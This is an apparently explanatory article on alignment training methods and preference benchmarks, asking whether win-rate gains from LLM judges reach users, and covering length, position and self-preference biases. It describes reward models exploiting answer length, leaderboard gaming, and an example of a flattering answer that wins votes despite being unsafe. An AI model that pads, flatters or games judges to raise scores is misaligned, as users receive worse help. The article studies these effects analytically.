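# Do gains on preference benchmarks reach users? How comparisons of alignment training methods are measured

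## What is being compared, and what would count as a gain for users?

Alignment training is the stage in building a language model at which developers adjust its answers to be closer to what people want. Developers can choose among several methods, and a paper that proposes a new one usually supports it with a score on a preference benchmark, which compares the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts with those of a baseline model. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to choose between answers in place of a person, picks the better answer in each pair. The model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer is picked. Users of the model aren't involved in this process, so it takes separate evidence to show that a higher win rate benefits them.

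A comparison by Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, is typical. They started with Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and trained it to imitate example conversations. They then trained several copies of the resulting model further, using the same data but different methods. One copy was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard method, and another with LSC-DPO, their modification of it. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, the DPO copy won 17.7% of the comparisons and the LSC-DPO copy won 21.1%. With a statistical correction for answer length, the figures are 19.2% and 22.7%. The standard errors are typically 1.0 to 1.2 points, so noise is an unlikely but possible explanation for the gap.

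The raw gap amounts to about 27 extra wins over GPT-4 Turbo out of 805 prompts, but people using either 8B model don't have GPT-4 Turbo's answer to compare with. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the copy with fewer wins scored a point higher.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) includes two answers to a question about telling real interest in a conversation from mere politeness. Both came from 7B models with the same starting point. The model trained with DPO wrote a flat list of six signs, while the model trained with SimPO, a rival method, grouped its signs as bullet points under three headings. Meng and colleagues thought the second answer was clearer, and it may be. But much of the advice is the same, including eye contact, follow-up questions, body language and whether the person gets in touch later, so a reader would probably notice the layout first.

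### How the models are trained

In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it what an answer looks like, by training it to reproduce good example answers to prompts.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people's judgements between two answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The next stage therefore uses preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both answers and a person chooses between them. Now a model often makes the choice. UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the 8B models above, has AI-generated labels. For some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt, scored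 them with a small ranking model, and paired the best with the worst. So in the opening case, no person compared two answers in either training or testing.

To learn from pairs, one needs a rule that connects choices to scores. Most of these methods take it from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

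$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The assumption restricts how preferences can relate to each other, and real preferences need not fit that restriction. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example: if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 78% of the time, because the odds multiply.

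The same formula can give each whole model a single strength score, which allows a rough answer to the question about the user. The odds of beating GPT-4 Turbo are 0.215 for the DPO copy and 0.267 for the LSC-DPO copy, a ratio of 1.24. If the formula holds and users choose as the judge does, a user who saw answers from both copies would pick the LSC-DPO answer about 55 times in 100. By the same arithmetic, the DPO copy would beat the SFT checkpoint between 77 and 85 times in 100, depending on whether one corrects for length. Most of the improvement comes from doing preference training at all, and the choice between two good methods, which is the subject of most method papers, adds much less.

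Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer people prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

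where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without that price the model can drift into kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

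DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result: the best possible model under the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the language model's own probabilities:

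$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $g(y)$ is the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that its reference gives. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69, the value for a coin flip. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes only the preferred answer ten times likelier, the loss on that pair falls to 0.58. It falls by the same amount if the preferred answer's probability doesn't change and the rejected answer becomes ten times less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. Training can therefore widen the gap without making the preferred answer any likelier. Meng and colleagues offer this as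 one possible reason why maths scores tend to drop after this kind of training.

Each training step also gives more weight to pairs that the model still puts in the wrong order, and the weight shrinks as the gap grows. LSC-DPO adjusts $\beta$ during training to hold that weight near a chosen level. It is a small change to a familiar recipe, like many of the methods in this literature. Four other variants turn up in nearly every results table:

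- SimPO drops the reference model, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, and asks for a minimum margin between the preferred and the rejected answer.
- KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived from a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses, needs only a good-or-bad label on each single answer.
- ORPO merges the preference step into supervised fine-tuning through a penalty on the odds of the rejected answer relative to the preferred one, a choice that *ORPO* (2024) defends as gentler than a ratio of probabilities.
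- IPO steers the gap towards a fixed target, since DPO can push a model towards giving one answer with certainty; *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) derives it from the aim of raising preference probabilities directly.

### Why win rate, and what it leaves open

A model's win rate against a baseline is an average over prompts, the model's answers to them, and the baseline's answers.

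$$\text{Win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{model}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{baseline}}\big[\,p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\,\big]$$

There is a good argument for caring about this number. Zhang and Ranganath asked which ways of scoring a model are faithful to preference data, and set two conditions. The first, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, with one prompt, one answer from the model and one from the baseline. The score must go up whenever the probability that the model's answer wins goes up. The second, prevalence-consistency, requires prompts to count in proportion to how common they are. If 30% of prompts are about cooking and 70% about tax, the overall score must be 30% of the cooking score plus 70% of the tax score. The model's answers and the baseline's answers must likewise count in proportion to how often each is given.

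Any set of prompts and answers is a mixture of simplest cases, so the mixture condition requires the score to be a weighted average over those cases, and preference-consistency determines what is averaged. The result is the formula above, except that one may first apply some increasing function $h$ to each probability. Zhang and Ranganath call this general form the $h$-win rate and prove that no other score meets both conditions.

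Ranking accuracy and the DPO loss are popular alternatives to win rate, but both fail. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in a fixed dataset that a model orders correctly, and it doesn't measure whether the model would ever write those answers. The DPO loss can improve while the win rate gets worse, because training can improve the order of two answers in the dataset while making the model more likely to write a third, worse answer that the dataset does not contain. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that developers should pick checkpoints by win rate rather than by loss. That is sensible, but it means the judge's preferences can influence training well before the final test.

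The choice of $h$ can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model wins 60% of the time on every prompt, and another wins 95% of the time on half the prompts and 15% on the rest. The first has the higher plain win rate, 60% to 55%. But squaring the probabilities before averaging, which is a valid choice of $h$, puts the second ahead. The theorem does not determine which model a user should want.

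The proof is about what one can extract from preference data, taking the prompts, the baseline and the preferences as given. Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge that whoever runs the evaluation chooses the prompts, the baseline and the source of the preferences. In their own experiments, the preferences came from a judge model they had trained, which both labelled the training data and scored the results.

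So the theorem doesn't specify whose preferences count. It also doesn't specify which prompts to use, and the choice of prompts alone can reverse a result. Suppose the old method wins 20% of the time on both writing and coding prompts, while the new one wins 30% on writing and 15% on coding. On an even mix, the new method wins 22.5% of the time, compared with 20% for the old one. For users who write code in four out of five prompts, the new method wins only 18% of the time, while the old one still wins 20%. The theorem also doesn't specify how people express a preference. Choosing between two answers side by side, giving a single answer a thumbs-up and deciding to come back tomorrow all express preferences in some sense, but they may not agree.

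### From the judge's verdict to the user

Researchers can measure a gain at several points between the benchmark result and the effect on users. The cheapest measure is the judge's verdict. Next comes the choice of an annotator paid to compare answers, then a user's vote between two answers to their own question. The remaining measures are live users' behaviour, their success at the task, and their opinion once they know how things turned out. This order reflects distance from the judge, not a strict causal sequence, since a method could in principle help people with their tasks without winning a vote.

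A gain measured by an LLM judge may not hold for human annotators, and a gain measured by either may not reach users. An LLM judge may reward features that people do not care about, such as extra length or tidy formatting. Annotators read prompts that someone else wrote and often follow written guidelines, while users know why they asked the question. The benchmark's prompts may also differ greatly from users' own.

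Votes have a different weakness as a guide to ordinary use. Voters compare two answers, but users normally see only one and may not notice a difference that is obvious side by side. Live users' behaviour also depends on speed, price and habit. The cleanest way to measure it is an A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two model versions and compares what they do. Even then, it is hard to tell from behaviour whether users benefited, since a long session can mean that the user is absorbed or that the early answers were useless. Task success is closer to what matters, but measuring it usually requires a task with a checkable result. Users' later opinions can reflect problems that such a check misses, but many users never find out whether the advice was good.

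Few studies follow one pair of models from training through benchmarks to users. Many compare finished models from different companies, which differ in size, data and much else besides alignment method, so users' votes between them are weak evidence about whether DPO or SimPO is better. A fair test of a method needs two models with the same starting checkpoint. Meng and colleagues partly met this standard when they submitted their best SimPO model to Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, and it ranked above the model they had started from. That result compares SimPO with no further training, rather than with DPO.

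A method's advantage on a benchmark transfers if the method is also ahead on a measure taken from users, and by enough to matter. A real difference can still be too small to matter, and small differences take many votes to detect. With conventional error rates, telling a 55% preference from an even split takes roughly 800 independent votes, and telling 51% from an even split takes about 20,000. A small user study that finds no difference between two methods is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

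### Satisfaction and helpfulness

The measures also track different things. User satisfaction is how happy people are with the answers to their own requests, as shown by ratings, reactions or continued use. Helpfulness is whether an answer makes the user more successful at the task, which can be judged only from the outcome.

Suppose someone about to cook a chicken asks two models how best to rinse it. One replies warmly, with four steps for rinsing the bird and patting it dry. The other replies that rinsing raw chicken splashes bacteria around the sink and that cooking it through is what makes it safe. The first answer fits what the cook already believed and gives exactly what the question asked for, so it may well get the thumbs-up and win the vote, and the cook may return the next day with another question. Every measure of satisfaction would then record a success, even if somebody in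 the house fell ill, because nobody is likely to blame the chatbot.

Rafailov and colleagues raised a related worry about pretraining. They argued that a model should be able to recognise a misconception that half of people hold, but should not repeat it as true in half of its answers. Preference training is supposed to select the better behaviour, but it can do so only where the person or model labelling the pairs can judge them more accurately than the cook.

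## How do the main preference benchmarks produce a score?

Papers on alignment training rely on three preference benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Each uses an LLM judge, but they differ in their prompts, baseline and how they calculate the score, so a three-point gain doesn't mean the same thing on each.

### AlpacaEval 2

The previous section's question about telling real interest from politeness can serve as an example prompt. The model under test writes an answer. GPT-4 Turbo's answer is stored in advance, because the benchmark uses the same baseline for every model. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It receives the question, with the two answers in random order, and its output gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. A probability of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the model's total. The win rate is the total over all prompts divided by the number of prompts, 805.

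The 17.7% that Qu and colleagues reported for their DPO copy is therefore an average probability and only loosely a count of wins. A model could get this score by winning about 142 prompts outright and losing the rest, or by coming close to GPT-4 Turbo on many prompts and beating it on few. One advantage of averaging probabilities is that a near-tie counts as about half a win, whereas forcing the judge to pick a winner would add noise because the pick would be nearly random.

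*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval's prompts as meant to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The benchmark began as a development tool for Alpaca and later became a public leaderboard. A model's score is its win rate against a baseline model. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if a model scores 30% against the baseline, the baseline scores 70% against that model. Papers usually report the raw win rate alongside a length-controlled one, which estimates what the result would have been if both models' answers had been equally long.

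### Arena-Hard

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose prompts meant to distinguish between strong models. Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users and removed duplicates, non-English text and conversations with more than one turn. Software sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each prompt by how many of seven qualities it had, including specificity, complexity and a need for specialist knowledge. Game development and mathematical proofs scored higher than flirty texting. Li and colleagues dropped every prompt that scored below 6 and every topic that averaged below 5, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

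Hard prompts separate models better. Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and counted two models as clearly different if their 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. The selected prompts clearly separated 86.7% of model pairs, compared with 75.6% for 250 random prompts from the same collection. But a score on hard prompts doesn't reflect what people usually ask, so Arena-Hard fails Zhang and Ranganath's prevalence condition by design. Someone who mainly wants help with text messages can learn little from the result.

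In the original version, the judge is GPT-4 Turbo and the baseline is an older GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution to the prompt, then compares the model's answer with the baseline's and gives one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A heavy loss lowers the model's score more than a narrow one. The judge repeats each comparison with the answers in the opposite order, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into a strength score for each model, which is used to calculate its win rate against the baseline.

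The published confidence interval comes from bootstrapping. A program draws a new set of verdicts at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. It repeats this 100 times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores. With 500 independent wins and losses and a true win rate of 30%, the interval would extend about four points either way, which is more than many of the gaps between training methods.

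Arena-Hard v2.0, released in 2025, has 500 new technical prompts and 250 for creative writing. It uses newer judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The baseline on the technical prompts is OpenAI's o3-mini, which is much stronger than the old GPT-4 baseline. The same model will get quite different scores on the two versions, so readers need to check which one was used when a table lists only "Arena-Hard".

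### MT-Bench

MT-Bench is the oldest of the three. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced it in 2023, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It has 80 questions across eight categories, such as writing, maths and role-play, and each question has a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

The usual version of MT-Bench scores a model without comparing it to a baseline. GPT-4 reads the conversation and grades each reply from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average of its 160 grades. MT-Bench is still a preference benchmark in the sense used here, because the grade is the judge's opinion. But its score isn't a win rate, so a rise from 7.3 to 7.5 doesn't measure how often anyone would choose the new model's answer.

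Good models also bunch together near the top of the scale. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models on all three benchmarks, using the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2:

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per model | 805 | 500 | 160 |
| Judging cost per model (2024) | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Model pairs with clearly different scores | 83.2% | 87.4% | 22.6% |

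These were finished models, which differ from each other far more than two copies of one 8B model trained with different methods. If MT-Bench can distinguish fewer than a quarter of such pairs, it will rarely distinguish DPO from a close variant. Meng and colleagues had this problem when they used MT-Bench to compare training methods.

### Arena

The best-known benchmark scored by people is Arena, a public website that was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until January 2026. In each "battle", according to Arena's *FAQ*, a user types their own request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names and draws a new pair. Only votes made while the names are hidden count towards the rankings, which Arena calculates with a Bradley–Terry model.

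By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. Its text leaderboard rests on a smaller number: on 22 November, Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527, seven points ahead of the next model. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

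so a seven-point lead means winning about 51% of votes. The leader's 34-point advantage over the model in fifteenth place means about 55%. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model 222 points behind, should win more than one vote in five against it.

Separating ratings this close takes a lot of votes. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source code for calculating the ratings, includes an example that uses a public dataset of about 140,000 votes, and the top model's 95% interval there is roughly ±6.5 points. The full leaderboard uses far more data, but positions near the top can still be uncertain. Since November 2025, LMArena has shown a range of ranks beside each model's position.

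Arena also lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. A developer can try several versions and release the one that scores highest. Critics have objected that the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. They also complained that the site shows the big companies' models more often. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

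Some recent scores on Arena's leaderboard are predictions of how users will vote. In July 2026, the company introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on past votes to score a new model in under an hour. Arena labels these scores and updates them once enough people have voted.

### From votes to agent sessions

Votes suit short answers better than agents' work, because an agent may spend a long time running commands and editing files before there is anything to judge. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), the median coding task with Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting takes an hour and costs $33. Few users would want to wait for two such tasks to finish in order to compare them.

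In June 2026 Arena therefore launched a separate leaderboard for agents. Arena gives each session a randomly chosen model and records what happens. At launch it measured five things:

- whether the user finally approved or disapproved of the work
- whether the user's praise outnumbered their complaints
- whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it
- how many further commands the agent needed to recover from a command-line error
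- whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

For each signal $Y$, the estimated effect of model $m$ is its average result minus the average over all $K$ models:

$$\tau_m = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid j]$$

The headline score was the average of these effects. On 13 August, after nearly 1.8 million sessions, Arena (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first among 49 models, with a net improvement of 12.19%. Random assignment makes this much like an A/B test, and users see one model's work at a time. But approval and praise still measure satisfaction. The two technical signals measure how cleanly an agent works, but an agent can work cleanly and still deliver a spreadsheet with the wrong totals. None of the five signals is an independent check that the finished work is right.

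The definitions have also changed quickly. The correction signal at first covered only what happened after a user pointed out a mistake, so a model earned nothing for getting things right immediately and had more chances to score if it made more mistakes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a fix for this on 30 September. On 12 October, Arena replaced the error-recovery signal with a count of failures per command, and an LLM judge now decides what counts as a failure. Many models changed rank as a result.

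By 22 November, the coding index covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models. Claude Fable 5.2 led it by 107 points but ranked eighth on the text leaderboard, while Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in text and seventh in coding. People bring different tasks to the two leaderboards, so the difference in rankings doesn't show that votes conflict with outcomes.

### How often judges agree with people

The case for using LLM judges goes back to Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper, which compared GPT-4's choices with about 3,000 votes from human experts on pairs of MT-Bench answers. When both sides picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. Random guessing would give 50% without ties and about 33% with them.

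Those numbers date from 2023 and came from an easy test. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to follow instructions, so many pairs had an obvious winner. Agreement approached 100% for the most unequal pairs of models and fell to about 70% for the closest. Two copies of a model trained with rival methods are a close pair, so 70% is a better guide than 85% for papers that compare methods.

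A judge that agrees with people on 70% of pairs can understate or overstate a gain, depending on the kind of mistakes it makes. If people prefer the new method's answers 55% of the time and the judge's errors are spread evenly, the reported win rate will be 52%. Random errors therefore make a real gain look smaller. Systematic errors are worse, because a judge that tends to err in favour of longer answers can report a gain where people would see none.

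Judges have improved since 2023, but so have the models they compare. In July 2026, Arena reported that its own reward model predicted users' votes 8 to 10% more accurately than judges built on GPT-5 and Gemini 3. It found that those judges did poorly when two strong answers had different merits and neither was clearly better. The reward model had an advantage because it was trained on millions of votes from the same site, so some of what it learned may be specific to the taste of Arena's users. Still, general-purpose judges evidently miss patterns in people's choices that a model can learn.

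LLM judges also tend to favour their own writing. Arena reported in September 2026 that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers and then judges them. If it has the same bias, every other model's score is too low. The bias might lower the scores of two training methods equally and leave their order intact, but a method that taught its model to write more like GPT-4 Turbo could score higher because of the resemblance.

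### The order of the answers

An LLM judge may change its verdict when the same two answers swap places, which is called position bias. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of very similar quality. GPT-4, acting as judge, made the same choice in both orders for only 65% of the pairs. When its choice changed, it usually chose whichever answer came first.

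Newer models still show position bias. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists results from an April test of 27 models. The best of them changed its choice in 19.8% of cases when the order changed.

One can describe the bias by adding a term $b$ to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the chance of the first answer winning is

$$p(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 + b)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two answers' scores. Swapping the order puts $b$ on the other side. Arena-Hard does this for every prompt. AlpacaEval 2 randomises the order instead, so the bias roughly evens out over 805 prompts but adds some noise. MT-Bench's grading avoids the problem because the judge sees one model's answers at a time. For comparing pairs, Zheng and colleagues suggested a stricter rule, under which an answer wins only if the judge picks it in both orders, and anything else is a tie.

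Swapping the order of the answers stops the bias from favoring either model, but the bias still pulls win rates toward 50%. If $b = 1$, the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 73% of the time. If a model would win 80% of comparisons without the bias, this judge picks its answer 92% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, for an average of 76%. A judge that always chose the first answer would give every model exactly 50%.

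People have position bias too. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. It found that votes in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the user had already been talking to. Before counting these votes towards its text rankings, Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry model, much like $b$ above, to estimate the two effects and keep them out of the models' ratings.

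### Why papers keep using these benchmarks

Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO in 2024 with results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Researchers were still using AlpacaEval 2 as evidence for new methods in 2026, as in Qu and colleagues' comparison of DPO with LSC-DPO.

Cost is a large part of why researchers use automated benchmarks instead of Arena's human votes. A paper that tests five methods on four starting models has 20 models to score. At the 2024 prices that Li and colleagues give, judging them all would cost about $200 on AlpacaEval 2 and $400 on Arena-Hard. They say Arena needs more than 10,000 votes per model, which an academic group can't collect for each setting it wants to try. Dubois and colleagues say live human evaluation costs too much to use during development. Developers also need speed because they want to compare checkpoints while they can still change the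 training run, and an Arena ranking based on votes takes days.

Researchers keep using old benchmark versions because they can compare new results with earlier ones only if the prompts, baseline and judge stay the same. AlpacaEval 2 therefore still uses the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as its baseline, which Arena ranked 284th out of 427 models in November 2026. This is not a serious problem for ranking 8B models that win a fifth of their comparisons with it. But a current leading model would beat the baseline so often that win rates would leave little room to distinguish between two good training methods.

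## How much of a reported gain is length?

A model can raise its AlpacaEval score just by writing more. Dubois and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's baseline, which normally scores 50%. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Claude 2.1 scored 9.2% with the concise instruction and 24.4% with the detailed one.

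A one-sentence instruction caused these swings, without any training. They are far larger than the 3.4-point gap between DPO and LSC-DPO in Qu and colleagues' comparison. A training method can therefore win on this benchmark just by lengthening answers, which preference training usually does.

### Why preference training makes answers longer

The bias toward longer answers starts in the preference data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that the preferred answer in a pair was also the longer one 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a set of human judgements on long answers to questions, 59.6% in a set built from Stack Exchange upvotes, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of machine-written conversations. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that preferred answers were generally longer across 14 widely used preference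 datasets.

This tilt is slight, but reward models exaggerate it. Singhal and colleagues' reward model for WebGPT identified the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time, yet among answers to the same prompt, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. To find out why, they tracked the model's confidence on each pair during training. Its confidence stayed low on most pairs. Where it was confident, it mostly scored the longer answer higher, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter one. The model had learned little besides length, which is an easy pattern to learn.

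Singhal and colleagues then trained 7B models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Answers grew longer on all three datasets. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide (tokens are the word pieces that models read and write) and compared the reward before and after training within each band. They also ran PPO with the reward model replaced by a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length.

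| | Tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate over SFT, normal reward | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, but the length of the answers doesn't seem to fully explain how the judge, a group of prompted OpenAI models, chose between them. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the ordinary PPO model, and won almost as often. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. So training towards a length must have changed the answers in other ways too. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL term, which penalizes repetitive padding and may have pushed the model to be more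 descriptive. The experiment does show that the learned reward added very little beyond what a target length achieved.

Those were early reward models, but better ones still have the bias. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested ten of the reward models ranked highest in August 2024 and found strong length bias in eight.

DPO also lengthens answers, even though it has no separate reward model. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8B model on two sets of human preferences. In the first, conversations with an assistant, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the second, summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The DPO models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

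Park and colleagues then checked how the reward implied by a DPO model's probabilities varied with length. They found little or no correlation on answers from the dataset, but length accounted for 30 to 46% of the variation in reward on answers the trained model wrote. The DPO loss covers only answers in the dataset, so training does not correct a bias that appears only in other answers.

Answers nearly doubled in length during the first tenth of a pass through the conversation data, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. Further training made answers longer without raising the win rate.

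### How judges compare with people

People also tend to prefer longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, measures whether judges favour them more than people do. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama-3.3-70B 9.9 points more. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about two points less. When people called two answers equal and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. This matters when researchers compare two good training methods, because many of the answers will be about equally good.

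The effect can be larger in specialist fields. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM judges on medical questions, found that an answer twice as long as another ranked 1.31 places higher on average when the question and judge were the same. In six-turn conversations, it ranked three places higher. Some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher rank, since a doctor may want the extra detail.

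### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first, because people in their data had a similar bias toward longer answers. They changed their minds when it turned out that teams competing on the leaderboard could exploit the bias.

One of the entries that benefited was a 7B Mistral model from Snorkel AI, a data company. Snorkel AI trained it with three rounds of DPO on the model's own answers, which a small model called PairRM had ranked. In January 2024 it reached second place, behind GPT-4 Turbo. According to Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024), the company noticed that both PairRM and the AlpacaEval judge favoured long answers, and it asked for a correction. The correction lowered its own score from 34.9% to 30.0%.

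Snorkel's answers averaged 2,616 characters, and Claude 3 Opus's averaged 1,388. Claude 3 Opus had a raw score of 29.0%, six points behind Snorkel, but with length control it scored 40.4%, ten points ahead.

The correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt $x$:

$$P(\text{win on } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh(\Delta_x/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

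- The model term is the overall strength of the tested model $m$ minus that of the baseline $b$.
- In the length term, $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The function tanh flattens out towards 1 and −1, so each extra paragraph adds less than the one before. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length affects this model's results.
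- The prompt term allows for some prompts being harder than others. The number $\gamma_x$ describes the prompt, and $\psi_m$ and $\psi_b$ describe how strongly each model's results depend on it.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, as if the two answers had been equally long, and average the predictions over all prompts:

$$\text{Length-controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

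Suppose the model term is −1.0, the length coefficient is 0.6 and the prompt term is zero. On a prompt where the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, tanh(1) is 0.76, so length adds 0.46. The total is −0.54, which gives a win probability of about 37%. Without the length term, the total is −1.0 and the probability is about 27%, so length accounts for about ten of the 37 percentage points. If the answer were two standard deviations longer, the uncorrected probability would rise only to 40%, because tanh levels off.

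Dubois and colleagues estimate the prompt difficulties once, from all models on the leaderboard, and fit the other numbers separately for each model, so a new entry doesn't change old scores.

A developer could also game the length correction by cutting answers down to a few characters on every prompt where the model did badly. Short answers would then coincide almost perfectly with losses, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$, which lowered the controlled rate to 12.2% and barely affected entries that hadn't been manipulated.

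In the verbosity test, length control narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of scores from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also brought the benchmark's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. But Claude 2.1's score still rose from 18.2% with the concise instruction to 30.3% with the detailed one, and a 12-point gap is more than enough to hide the difference between two training methods.

If length explains part of one method's lead over another, the lead should shrink after length control. LSC-DPO led DPO by 3.4 points before length control and 3.5 points after it, so by this estimate length explains none of its lead.

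### Length as information

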